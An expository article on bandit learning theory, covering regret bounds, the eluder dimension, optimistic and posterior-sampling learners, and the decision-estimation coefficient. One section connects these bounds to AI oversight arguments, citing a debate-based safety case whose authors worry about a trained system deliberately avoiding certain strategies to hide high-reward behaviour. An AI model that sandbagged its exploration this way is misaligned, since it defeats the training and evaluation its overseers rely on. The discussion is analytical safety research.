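# Eluder dimension and decision-estimation coefficients for bandits with general reward functions

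## Learning from rewards when there are too many actions to try

The eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient measure how hard it is to find a good action by trial and error in a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner, usually an algorithm, repeatedly takes an action and sees its reward, but never finds out what reward the other actions would have given. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler in front of a row of them learns about a machine only by playing it. The same description fits a doctor choosing among treatments, or a language model that answers a prompt with one response and gets a score for that response alone.

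Classical regret bounds for bandits grow with the number of available actions. This is reasonable when the actions are ten treatments, but it makes the bounds useless when the actions are texts, because there are too many to try. The eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient replace the number of actions with a quantity that depends on which reward functions the learner considers possible.

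### Rounds, rewards and regret

In each round t = 1, …, T, the learner picks an action a_t from a set of K actions and observes a noisy reward r_t between 0 and 1. The mean reward of action a is f⋆(a), where f⋆ is a fixed function that the learner does not know. In many applications the learner also sees a context before choosing, such as a patient's history or a user's prompt, but the simplest version has no contexts. For a language model, the simplest version has one fixed prompt, and each action is a whole response.

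Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing f⋆ in advance. If a⋆ is the action with the highest mean reward, then

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A learner that spends 1,000 rounds on an action worth 0.6 when the best one is worth 0.9 has a regret of 300. Rounds spent experimenting count in full toward regret. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that Regret(T)/T goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. For example, a regret of 2√T averages 0.2 per round after 100 rounds and 0.002 after a million.

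Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, so it can abandon a good action and never discover the mistake. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two actions. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose the learner tries each once and then always takes the one with the better average. With probability 1/4, the risky action gives 0 on its only trial. The learner then never tries it again and loses 1/4 per round on average. If it could see both rewards in every round, the same greedy rule would soon lead it to switch to the risky action.

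### The price of K unrelated actions

A learner therefore has to keep exploring, and the standard way is optimism, also called the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. The learner tracks the average reward and a margin of error for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum of the two. As long as every action's true mean reward lies within its margin of the average, the regret in a round is at most twice the margin of the action taken. So the action is either nearly as good as the best one or had a wide margin, which the new observation narrows.

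After n tries of an action, its margin is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. The margins over those n tries add up to about 2√n. The total over all K actions is largest when the learner divides its T rounds evenly among them, which gives about 2K√(T/K) = 2√(KT). Regret is therefore at most of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor.

No algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT) with K actions and T rounds. Suppose one action is better than the rest by a gap of about √(K/T). To tell a gap Δ from noise, a learner needs to try the action about 1/Δ² times. Here that is T/K, the average number of tries per action. The learner can therefore easily miss the better action for most of the T rounds, with total regret of order T·√(K/T) = √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin prove a lower bound of this order for rewards with Gaussian noise.

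There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each response is a separate action, a regret bound of order √(KT), for K actions and T rounds, is vacuous for any number of rounds that anyone could run.

Building a response token by token does not by itself make learning possible. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) studies a learner that picks tokens one at a time and observes a reward only for the finished sequence. Learning is impossible in this setting without some structure on the reward. If rewards are linear and satisfy an added assumption about how the rewards of different sequences relate, the learner can achieve regret of order √T over T rounds.

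### Assuming a class of reward functions

In general, we can state such an assumption by choosing a function class F, the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. F might contain all linear functions of some list of features of the response, or all functions that a neural network of a given design can compute. The learner then assumes that the true reward function f⋆ is in F, which is called realizability. The guarantees below depend on this restriction.

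In supervised learning, where a learner predicts outcomes from examples it does not choose, a class of this kind makes it possible to learn even when the number of possible inputs is infinite. For a finite class under realizability, the expected squared error after T examples is of order log |F| / T, where |F| is the number of functions in the class. This rate does not depend on the number of inputs. Foster and Rakhlin also give a version for inputs that arrive one at a time in any order, even one picked by an adversary, in which the total squared error over all rounds is of order log |F|.

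The reason is easiest to see for a learner that predicts probabilities. The learner starts with equal weight 1/|F| on every function, predicts with the weighted average, and after each outcome shifts weight towards the functions that gave that outcome a high probability. It assigns the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/|F| times the probability that the true function assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the true function by at most log |F|, however long the sequence.

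The logarithm keeps the data requirement manageable even when the function class is very large. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16 billion) functions, so log |F| is at most about 1.1 × 10^10. That is a lot of data, but it is comparable to the amounts used in real training runs, unlike 10^470.

The analogous result for bandits would be regret of order √(T log |F|), with no dependence on the number of actions K. Foster and Rakhlin achieve part of this. When the learner sees a context in each round and chooses among K actions, they obtain regret of order √(K T log |F|). This bound doesn't depend on the number of contexts, which may be infinite, but it still grows with K. For a language model, this means that a good function class can handle the variety of prompts, but the bound still depends on the number of possible responses.

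### A needle among K actions

The hope fails, and a very small class is enough to defeat it. Number the actions from 1 to K and let F contain K functions, one for each action:

f_i(a) = 1/2 + 1/2 if a = i, and f_i(a) = 1/2 otherwise.

In the needle class, each function assigns reward 1 to one action and 1/2 to all the others. The class contains K functions, so log |F| is only log K.

Suppose the rewards have no noise. The learner tries action 1 and receives 1/2, which rules out f_1. The other K − 1 functions all assign action 1 a reward of exactly 1/2, so the observation doesn't favour any of them. If action 2 also gives 1/2, that rules out only f_2. After n failed tries, K − n functions remain, and the learner has no more reason to prefer one untried action over another than it had at the start. Each failure rules out one function, whereas a well-chosen yes-or-no question could have ruled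 out half of them.

Suppose the needle is equally likely to be any of the K actions. Then in any search order, an average of (K − 1)/2 failures come before it, and each failure adds 1/2 to the regret. If the number of rounds T is at least K, the expected regret is therefore at least (K − 1)/4. If T is much smaller than K, the learner most likely never finds the needle, and its regret is close to T/2, the worst possible. In both cases regret is at least of order min(K, T), which is the lower bound that Foster and Rakhlin state. The bound holds for any search order, so randomising the search does not help. Since it is an average over the possible needles, the regret is at least this large for at least one of them.

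With a million actions and a million rounds, √(T log K) is about 3,700. The actual regret, averaged over needles, is about 250,000.

The needle class shows that accurate predictions about the actions a learner took are no evidence that it took the right ones. Prediction is trivial in this class because a learner that forecasts 1/2 for every action it has not tried makes at most one mistake, which reveals the needle. But the learner can try K − 2 different actions, forecast every reward correctly, and still not know which of the last two is the needle.

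### Estimation cost and exploration cost

The size of the class does not explain the difficulty, because two classes of the same size over the same actions can differ in regret by a factor of K. For example, the class f_i(a) = 1 − |a − i|/K, over the same K actions, also has K members, so log |F| is again log K. Its rewards fall steadily with distance from the best action, i. Without noise, trying action 1 once gives a reward of 1 − (i − 1)/K, so the learner can work out i and play it from then on.

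A regret bound therefore needs two parts. The estimation cost is the difficulty of learning F as a prediction problem, and for a finite class log |F| measures it. The exploration cost is the extra price of having to choose which rewards to observe. It depends on how much the reward of one action reveals about the others, and so on the actions and the function class together. A typical bound has the form

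Regret(T) ≲ √( exploration cost × T × log |F| ),

where ≲ hides constants and sometimes logarithms. For K unrelated actions the exploration cost is K, and the point of assuming a class is to get something much smaller. The two costs can come apart in either direction: the needle class is easy to estimate and expensive to explore, while a problem with two actions and very complicated contexts is the reverse. The eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient are both attempts to put a number on the exploration cost of an arbitrary class.

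### Where oversight arguments rely on regret

Some arguments for AI safety rest on bounds of this kind. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, considers settings where no small number of decisions can do much harm, so only average behaviour matters and developers can keep retraining the system on the decisions it meets. The goal is total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, where ρ caps the damage from a single decision and k is the delay before retraining. Christiano concedes that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, has such a guarantee only for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, but expects something similar to hold anyway. The bound also has no term for exploration. On a needle class with T = K, regret is about K/4, so the constant inside the O(·) would have to grow like √K. Christiano avoids part of this problem by comparing the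 system with the best model that training could find, but what training can find still depends on exploration.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), builds on this idea for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train the agent through debates between AI systems, rewarding the side that the judge finds right, and continue training during deployment to keep the error rate below a limit ε. One version of the claim is a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate that remains after the initial training. Per round, the √T term shrinks toward zero as T grows, while ρε′ remains. The argument also requires "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the system is not missing high rewards from strategies it has not tried, which Buhl and colleagues say they do not currently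 know how to get. They worry mainly about a system that avoids certain strategies on purpose, but the needle class shows that a learner trying to find the best strategy can also miss it. Even a good regret bound would cover only the average, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda notes that single errors could still occur under online training. The agenda also lists keeping the error rate at ε during deployment as an open problem.

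## Linear rewards and the eluder dimension

One action's reward can reveal a lot about the others when rewards are linear. Suppose a feature map φ turns each action a into a vector φ(a) of d numbers, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

f_θ(a) = ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ = θ_1 φ_1(a) + … + θ_d φ_d(a).

The learner knows φ but not the weights θ. If the actions are responses to a prompt, the features could include the response's length and the number of examples it gives. There may be 10^470 responses, but the learner only has to find the d weights in θ.

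### Two features, two observations

Take d = 2 and no noise. The learner tries an action with features (1, 0) and receives reward 0.5, so θ_1 = 0.5. It then tries an action with features (0.6, 0.8) and receives 0.54. The first feature accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.24 = 0.8 θ_2, so θ_2 = 0.3. The learner now knows the reward of every other action. An action with features (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.58, more than either action it has tried.

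If the second action's features had been (0.5, 0), its reward would have been 0.25. The learner could have predicted that from the first action's reward, and θ_2 would still be unknown. An observation gives new information about θ only if its feature vector is not a linear combination of earlier ones, and d such observations determine θ.

Suppose rewards are noisy, and the learner knows the mean reward of the second action, with features (1, 0.01), only to within 0.01. This action is new in the algebraic sense, but an error of 0.01 in its mean reward becomes an error of 1 in θ_2, so the learner still knows almost nothing about the reward of an action with features (0, 1). We therefore need to ask how far off a prediction can be when the learner knows the earlier rewards only approximately.

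### The definition

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduce the eluder dimension with the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time. The dimension measures how long she can do both.

Formally, an action a is ε-independent of the actions a_1, …, a_n if the class F contains two functions f and g with

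Σ_i (f(a_i) − g(a_i))² ≤ ε² and f(a) − g(a) > ε.

An action is ε-independent of earlier actions if two functions in F nearly agree on the earlier actions but differ by more than ε on the new one. The ε-eluder dimension of F is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

A later variant, which Foster and Rakhlin use, compares each function with the true one instead of with any other member of the class. Edim(F, ε) is then the length of the longest sequence a_1, …, a_m such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each a_i comes with a function f_i in F satisfying

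|f_i(a_i) − f⋆(a_i)| > ε′ and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(a_j) − f⋆(a_j))² ≤ ε′²,

for the worst choice of f⋆ in F. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, point out that this version is never larger than the original and is enough for all the applications in the literature. Edim means this version from here on.

The scale ε limits the combined error of f_i on the earlier actions and sets how large its error must be on the new one. Since the squared errors add up, a function that is off by ε/10 on each of 100 earlier actions has reached the limit. If ε is larger than the range of the rewards, no function can have an error that large, so no sequence qualifies. Because the definition requires the condition to hold only "for some ε′ ≥ ε", reducing ε never reduces the dimension. Over T rounds, a natural choice is ε = 1/√T, because errors below that size add up to at most √T.

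### K arms and needles

No action can appear twice in such a sequence, because a function that is within ε′ of the truth on an action when it first appears is still within ε′ when it appears again. The eluder dimension is therefore at most the number of actions K. For K unrelated actions, where F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, it is exactly K at any scale below 1. Let f⋆ be zero everywhere, and let f_i be 1 on action i and 0 elsewhere. Each f_i equals f⋆ on actions 1 to i − 1 and differs from it by 1 on action i.

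The needle class, whose functions give reward 1 to one action and 1/2 to the rest, has an eluder dimension almost as large. If the true needle is action K, the functions f_1, …, f_{K−1} form a sequence of length K − 1 at any scale below 1/2. So the eluder dimension reflects the difficulty of this class, while log |F| = log K does not.

The usual measures from supervised learning don't capture it either. Russo and Van Roy use the same class, with rewards 0 and 1, to compare the eluder dimension with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the standard measure of how much data a classifier needs. The VC dimension is the largest number of actions on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Here it is 1, because no function gives a 1 to two actions. By this measure the actions are strongly related, since finding a 1 on one would settle all the others. But exploration depends on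 what the learner's observations will reveal, and a learner searching for the needle nearly always sees a 0.

### Linear rewards: d log(1/ε)

For linear rewards, the dimension is of order d log(1/ε), however many actions there are. Assume that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1, and take a sequence a_1, …, a_m that meets the definition at scale ε. Write φ_i for φ(a_i) and w_i for the difference between the weights of f_i and the true weights, which has length at most 2. The definition then becomes

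|⟨w_i, φ_i⟩| > ε and Σ_{j<i} ⟨w_i, φ_j⟩² ≤ ε².

The proof that Li and colleagues give follows the determinant of a matrix that records how much the sequence has explored each direction,

V_i = (ε²/4) I + Σ_{j<i} φ_j φ_jᵀ.

1. The two parts of V_i contribute at most ε² each to w_iᵀ V_i w_i, so this quantity is at most 2ε².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w_i, φ_i⟩² ≤ (w_iᵀ V_i w_i)(φ_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ φ_i). The left side exceeds ε², so φ_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ φ_i > 1/2.
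3. Adding φ_i φ_iᵀ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by 1 + φ_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ φ_i, which is more than 3/2. After m actions, the determinant has grown by a factor of more than (3/2)^m.
4. It cannot grow that fast for long. Each feature vector adds at most 1 to the trace, and for a given trace the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The total growth is therefore at most (1 + 4m/(dε²))^d.

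Combining the last two steps gives (3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + 4m/(dε²). The left side grows exponentially in m/d and the right side linearly, so m/d is at most of order log(1/ε). There can be at most about 22 actions per feature at ε = 0.1, and about 35 at ε = 0.01.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows why the eluder dimension includes a logarithm and is not simply d. Take a single feature, a true weight of 0 and ε = 0.1, and consider actions whose feature values are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, in that order. A weight of 0.88 predicts 0.11 on the first action, which is wrong by more than ε. A weight of 0.44 predicts 0.11 on the second action but only 0.055 on the first, which is within ε. Weights of 0.22 and 0.11 likewise first err by more than ε on the third and fourth actions. Each later action doubles the feature value and reveals an error that was too small to detect on the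 earlier ones. The feature value can double about log₂(1/ε) times, and with d features the sequence can repeat these doublings for each one.

The length of the sequence depends heavily on the order of the actions. If the action with feature value 1 came first, any weight that fitted it to within 0.1 would fit all the others too, and the sequence would end after one step. The eluder dimension is defined by the worst order, which is the one that gives the longest sequence.

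Polynomial rewards are linear in products of the features, so the eluder dimension bound for linear rewards applies to them, with the number of products in place of the number of features. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, bound the eluder dimension of quadratic functions of p features by order p², up to logarithmic factors. For other classes, such as the parity functions and single neurons discussed later, the eluder dimension can be much smaller or much larger than the number of parameters suggests.

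### Optimism with a function class

With K separate actions, the optimistic learner kept a margin of error for each one. With a class F, it keeps a set of functions that are still plausible. In each round t, it does the following:

1. It finds the function f̂_t in F with the smallest total squared error on the rewards so far.
2. It forms the confidence set F_t of all functions in F whose total squared error is at most β² larger than that of f̂_t. For a finite class, β² = 8 log(|F|/δ), where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts.
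3. It takes the action to which some function in F_t assigns the highest reward.

β² depends on how long noise can make a wrong function fit the data as well as the true function f⋆. On average, the squared error of a function f exceeds that of f⋆ by Σ (f(a_s) − f⋆(a_s))² over past rounds s, but noise can hide some of this gap in any particular run. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, show that for any single f, with probability 1 − δ, the observed gap in every round is at least half this sum minus a constant times log(1/δ). Extending this to all functions in F at once replaces log(1/δ) with log(|F|/δ), which is how estimation error enters the regret bound.

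With high probability, the confidence set therefore always contains f⋆, and every function f in the set is close to f⋆ on the actions taken so far, with Σ (f(a_s) − f⋆(a_s))² ≤ 4β².

For linear rewards, the confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimated weights. The learner's optimistic value for an action a is the action's estimated reward plus a bonus, which is large if the learner has explored little in the direction of the feature vector φ(a). Taking an action reduces the bonus of every action whose feature vector is not orthogonal to that of the action taken, so the learner can rule out an action it has never tried.

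### Why the regret is of order √(Edim · T · log |F|)

The proof has three steps. The first bounds the regret by the learner's uncertainty about the actions it takes. Let the width w_t be the largest value of f(a_t) − f⋆(a_t) over the functions f in F_t. As long as f⋆ is in F_t, the optimistic value of the best action a⋆ is at least f⋆(a⋆). The learner chose a_t because its optimistic value was at least as high as that of a⋆. So the regret in round t is at most w_t, and the total regret is at most the sum of the widths.

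Next, a counting lemma limits how often the width can be large. For any α > 0, the number of rounds with w_t > α is at most

(4β²/α² + 1) · Edim(F, α).

To prove it, we set up N empty groups, where N is the smallest whole number greater than 4β²/α². We go through the rounds with w_t > α in order and put each action a_t into a group whose members it is α-independent of. Such a group always exists. If a_t were α-dependent on every group, then the function f in F_t that gives a_t its width, which is off by more than α on a_t, would have squared errors totaling more than α² on each group. Over all N groups, the squared errors would total more than Nα² > 4β², which is impossible for a function in the confidence set. Each action is α-independent of the earlier members of its group, so each group has at most Edim(F, α) members. Multiplying by N gives the lemma.

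The last step is to sort the widths from largest to smallest. Write D for Edim(F, 1/√T), and take rewards between 0 and 1, so that α ≤ 1 ≤ β². If the k-th largest width exceeds some α ≥ 1/√T, the lemma gives k ≤ 5β²D/α². So the k-th largest width is at most β√(5D/k), unless it is below 1/√T. Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, the widths add up to at most 2β√(5DT), plus √T for the small ones. Inserting the value of β² gives the result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

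Regret(T) ≲ √( Edim(F, 1/√T) · T · log(|F|/δ) ).

This bound has the form described earlier, with the eluder dimension measuring how much exploration is needed. On the needle class with T = K, the bound is about K√(log K), which is vacuous, as it must be for that class.

For an infinite class, log |F| is replaced by the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. For linear rewards, that logarithm is of order d log T, and the regret is at most of order d√T log T. According to Russo and Van Roy, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of log T. The bound is below T, and therefore informative, only once T exceeds roughly d². Ignoring logarithms, that takes about 10,000 rounds with 100 features and about 16 million with 4,000 features, a plausible number for a language model.

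For K unrelated actions, the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the class size are both of order K, so the general bound is of order K√T. A direct argument gives the sharper bound √(KT).

### What the bound needs

The bound assumes realizability. If the reward depends on something the features omit, the confidence set can shrink around a wrong function. The optimistic value of a⋆ may then be lower than its true reward, so the widths are no longer guaranteed to bound the regret.

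The bound also assumes the worst-case order of actions. A learner that chooses its own actions may never take them in the order that keeps it uncertain longest, so its regret can be far smaller than the bound. Russo and Van Roy also allow the available actions to change from round to round, which covers contexts. Each action is a pair of a prompt and a response, and the learner can only choose among pairs with the current prompt. The same proof works, and for linear rewards the bound depends on neither the number of prompts nor the number of responses. The worst-case assumption can be justified in this setting, because the learner no longer controls the order and prompts could arrive so that the most informative comparisons come last.

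Choosing an action is also hard in practice, because the learner has to search over all actions and all plausible functions at once. Russo and Van Roy concede that this may be "exceptionally difficult". With a neural network, even describing the set of plausible weights is hard. They offer posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) as an alternative. The learner starts from a prior distribution over F, draws one function from the posterior in each round, and takes the best action for that function. The same bound holds on average over the prior. This removes the search over plausible functions, but the learner still has to sample from the posterior and find the best action for the sampled function.

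Posterior sampling can also do better than optimistic algorithms in practice, because provable confidence sets tend to be too large. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear problem with 10 features and 100 actions over 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. An optimistic algorithm with a state-of-the-art confidence set had a regret of 339.7, while posterior sampling had 97.5. When they tuned the width of the optimistic margins by hand, the regret fell to 68.9, so most of the loss came from the margins that the theory prescribes rather than from optimism itself.

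Finally, the eluder dimension has to be small, and modest changes to a linear model can make it large. *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves that if the reward is a linear score passed through a curve that flattens out, the dimension can be exponential in the range of the scores. To avoid this, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) includes the slope of the curve in its definition of the dimension.

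### Kernels and information gain

The eluder dimension can be small even when the number of features d is infinite, as long as most features hardly affect the reward. Kernel methods are an example. A kernel k(a, b) = ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩ measures how similar two actions are, and the learner never has to write out the feature vectors. The class F contains all functions that are linear in φ with a weight vector of norm at most S.

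Researchers had already been measuring exploration for such classes by information gain. For a sequence of T actions, this is

γ = log det(I + K_T/λ),

where K_T is the T × T table of kernel values between the actions. If λ is the noise variance, γ is twice the information that the rewards give about a function drawn from the matching Gaussian prior. An action similar to earlier ones adds little to γ.

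Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, prove that the two measures are nearly the same for these classes. They set λ = (ε/2S)² and consider the critical information gain, which is the smallest number of observations at which even the most informative sequence gains at most a constant amount per observation. It equals the ε-eluder dimension up to constants and a factor logarithmic in 1/ε. The reason comes from the determinant argument above. An ε-independent action multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2, so it raises γ by more than log(3/2). Conversely, any action that raises γ by more than log 2 is ε-independent of its predecessors.

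The growth rate of the information gain γ depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how much each feature contributes. If the actions are points in n-dimensional space and the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−p), for large enough p, the largest possible γ after T rounds grows at most like T^((n+1)/(n+p)), up to logarithms. A standard regret bound for optimistic learning with kernels is of order γ√T when γ is large. With this growth rate, the bound is sublinear only if p > n + 2, so it requires smoother reward functions as n increases.

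Huang and colleagues know of no commonly used class with vector space structure and bounded eluder dimension, other than subsets of these kernel classes. They conjecture that for classes with this structure, the eluder dimension gives sublinear regret only when information gain does too. If they are right, the eluder dimension adds little to kernel theory for these classes and is mainly useful for extending results to classes without that structure.

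### Squared widths and logarithmic regret

All these bounds grow at least like √T, because the regret in a round can be as large as the width. If two actions look equally good to within w, the learner may choose the one that is worse by w. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a goal for which small errors cost much less. Instead of finding the best action, the learner tries to sample from the distribution

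π⋆(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η f⋆(a)),

where π_ref is a reference distribution, such as a base model's, and η > 0 sets how strongly to favour high rewards. This is the ideal outcome of much reinforcement learning on language models, in which training maximises the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The learner's regret in a round is the amount by which it falls short of the maximum of this objective.

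The objective is smooth, so it is nearly flat around its maximum, and an error of size w in the estimated rewards adds only about ηw² to the regret. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a learner that samples in proportion to π_ref(a) exp(η U_t(a)), where U_t(a) is the optimistic value of action a. They prove that its expected regret is at most (η/2) Σ w_t², apart from a small term for the chance that the confidence sets fail. The width w_t is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible rewards of the action taken. By the sorting argument, the k-th largest width is of order β√(D/k), so its square is of order β²D/k. Summing 1/k over T rounds gives log T, instead of the √T that comes from summing 1/√k.

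To control the squared widths directly, they use the squared eluder coefficient. It is the smallest number C such that, for every sequence of actions a_1, …, a_T and every sequence of function pairs f_t, g_t in F,

Σ_t (f_t(a_t) − g_t(a_t))² / (1 + Σ_{s<t} (f_t(a_s) − g_t(a_s))²) ≤ C.

Each term compares how much two functions disagree on the new action with how much they have disagreed so far. The eluder dimension counts the surprises above a given scale, whereas this sum weighs surprises of every size. Up to logarithms, C is of order K for K arms and d for linear rewards. The regret is then at most of order

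min{ √(β²CT), ηβ²C },

again up to logarithms, which for linear rewards is the smaller of d√T and ηd². With 100 features and η = 5, the second expression is 50,000 however long the learner runs. The first passes that after 250,000 rounds. The analysis assumes that the learner can sample exactly from its chosen distribution, and nobody has proved a lower bound that matches the joint dependence on T, η and the class.

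Logarithmic regret of this kind does not mean that the learner finds the best action. In the needle class with a million actions, a uniform reference distribution and η = 10, the target distribution gives the needle a probability of only 0.015%. A learner that ignores its observations and samples uniformly for a million rounds has a regret of about 14 against this target, but its ordinary regret is about 500,000.

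## Informative actions that pay badly and the decision-estimation coefficient

Optimistic algorithms and posterior sampling only take actions that might be the best. This restriction increases regret when an action known to give low reward would reveal which action is best. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how much regret exploration requires for a learner that can also take such actions.

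### The cheating code

Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the problem with a class they call the cheating code. It has K ordinary actions, whose mean rewards can be anything between 0 and 1, and log₂ K code actions, whose mean rewards encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary. The i-th code action has mean reward −1 if the i-th binary digit of that number is 1, and 0 if the digit is 0. For example, if K = 1,024, there are ten code actions, and the ordinary actions can be numbered from 0 to 1,023. If the best is number 5, or 0000000101 in binary, the eighth and tenth code actions have mean reward −1 and the other eight have 0.

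Every function in this class gives every code action a reward of at most 0, so the optimistic value of a code action is also at most 0. The best ordinary action always has a positive optimistic value, so an optimistic learner never takes a code action. Posterior sampling never takes one either, because an ordinary action is optimal for any function it draws.

Both methods therefore face K = 1,024 unrelated actions. Over T = 10,000 rounds, their regret is of order √(KT) = 3,200, which for posterior sampling is the regret under the worst prior.

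A learner that reads the code only has to tell 0 from −1 ten times. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner can take each code action 39 times and round each average to 0 or −1. It then has all ten digits right with a probability of 99%, and can play the best action from then on. Each of the 390 tries adds at most 2 to the regret, so the regret is at most 780. Without noise, ten tries would be enough, and the regret would be at most 20. In general, Foster and Rakhlin give a regret of order log₂ K · log(log₂ K / δ), where δ is the probability of misreading the code. This does not grow with T, and doubling the number of ordinary actions adds only one digit.

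The code actions do not have to be harmful. Foster and Rakhlin adapted their example from *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020), where each code action has a reward of either 0 or some Λ ≤ 1/2. One ordinary action has a reward of 1, the others have 1 − ε, and the learner has to rule out that one of the others has 1 + ε. Jun and Zhang give a regret of order (K/ε) log T for optimistic algorithms. Their own algorithm chooses a function with the lowest maximum reward among those that fit the data, then takes the actions that would be informative if that function were true. Its regret is of order (log₂ K / Λ²) log T. With K = 1,024, ε = 0.01 and Λ = 1/2, the factor in front of log T falls from about 100,000 to 40.

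Optimistic algorithms can miss informative actions even when rewards are linear. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), also by Russo and Van Roy, has an example with d features, of which only one matters. Each action combines a subset of m features and gives a reward of 1/m if the subset contains the right one, and 0 otherwise. The best action uses the right feature alone, so optimistic algorithms and posterior sampling test the features one at a time. A learner that tries half of the remaining candidates in each round needs only log₂ d rounds, or 10 for 1,024 features. If all features are equally likely to be the right one, this doesn't lower the expected reward, because every subset of the remaining candidates has the same average reward. But the example depends on noiseless rewards. With 1,024 features, the first subset's reward is either 1/512 or 0, and if the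 noise had a standard deviation of 1, a learner would need about 260,000 tries to tell which.

Gathering information can also lose more reward than it gains, depending on how long the learner can use it. Jun and Zhang consider a learner that knows f⋆ and collects evidence at the rate that is best in the long run. Over shorter horizons, this learner can do worse than an optimistic algorithm, and for some classes, including linear ones, its worst-case regret grows linearly with T. In the first example above, reading the code takes 390 rounds, which is pointless if there are only 100.

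### A game between regret and information

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define the DEC as the value of a game. The learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An adversary, who knows p, then chooses which function f in F is the true one. For reward functions, the DEC is

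dec_γ(F, f̂) = min_p max_{f ∈ F} E_{a∼p} [ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ (f(a) − f̂(a))² ],

where a_f is the best action under f.

The difference f(a_f) − f(a) is the regret of taking action a if f is true. The square (f(a) − f̂(a))² measures how far the reward of a would then be from the learner's estimate. A large error is useful to the learner because the observation will correct the estimate, so the game subtracts the square, multiplied by a weight γ > 0, from the regret. With γ = 100, an error of 0.1 in the estimated reward of the action taken offsets a regret of 1.

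The adversary therefore looks for a function under which the learner's actions are bad but their rewards are close to what the learner expects. If the DEC is small, no such function exists, and in every round the learner either does well or learns something. We write dec_γ(F) for the value with the worst estimate f̂, which can be any function in F or an average of several. We allow averages because many prediction methods, such as the weighted average described earlier, output them. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, under mild conditions, allowing any other f̂ would not increase dec_γ(F).

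In the needle class, the adversary has an easy time. Let f̂ be 1/2 on every action. If the adversary makes action i the needle, the learner's expected regret is (1 − p(i))/2 and the expected squared error is p(i)/4. The adversary will pick the action with the smallest p(i), so the learner does best to choose uniformly, and the value is

1/2 − (γ + 2)/(4K).

With a million actions and γ = 1,000, this is 0.49975. The learner loses almost 1/2 per round and gains almost no information, no matter how it plays.

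### Estimation-to-Decisions

The definition leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round t, the learner does the following:

1. It computes an estimate f̂_t from the actions and rewards so far, using any method for predicting rewards.
2. It finds the distribution p_t that solves the game for f̂_t.
3. It draws an action from p_t and observes the reward.

The regret bound has a short proof. Let e_t = E_{a∼p_t} [(f̂_t(a) − f⋆(a))²] be the expected squared error of the estimate on the action that the learner is about to take. Subtracting and adding γe_t, we can write the expected regret in round t as

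( E_{a∼p_t} [f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a)] − γe_t ) + γe_t.

The part in parentheses is the value of the game if the adversary chooses f⋆. By realizability, f⋆ is one of the adversary's options, and p_t minimises the value of the adversary's best option. So this part is at most dec_γ(F). Summing over all rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ dec_γ(F) · T + γ · Est, where Est = e_1 + … + e_T.

For a finite class, the weighted-average predictor keeps Est at order log(|F|/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

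This argument doesn't need confidence sets, an optimistic choice of action, or an estimate that is accurate everywhere. Est weights the error on each action by the probability that the learner takes it, so f̂_t can be completely wrong about actions that have zero probability under p_t. The learner chooses p_t so that if some action is much better than the ones it is likely to take, f̂_t must also have errors that Est counts.

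The value of γ remains to be chosen. For many classes, the DEC is at most D/γ for some number D. The regret bound is then DT/γ + γ · Est, which is smallest at γ = √(DT/Est), where it equals

2√(D · T · Est).

This bound has the same form as the eluder bound, with D measuring the reward lost to exploration. The best γ grows like √T, so a learner with more rounds gives up less reward per round to explore, but more in total.

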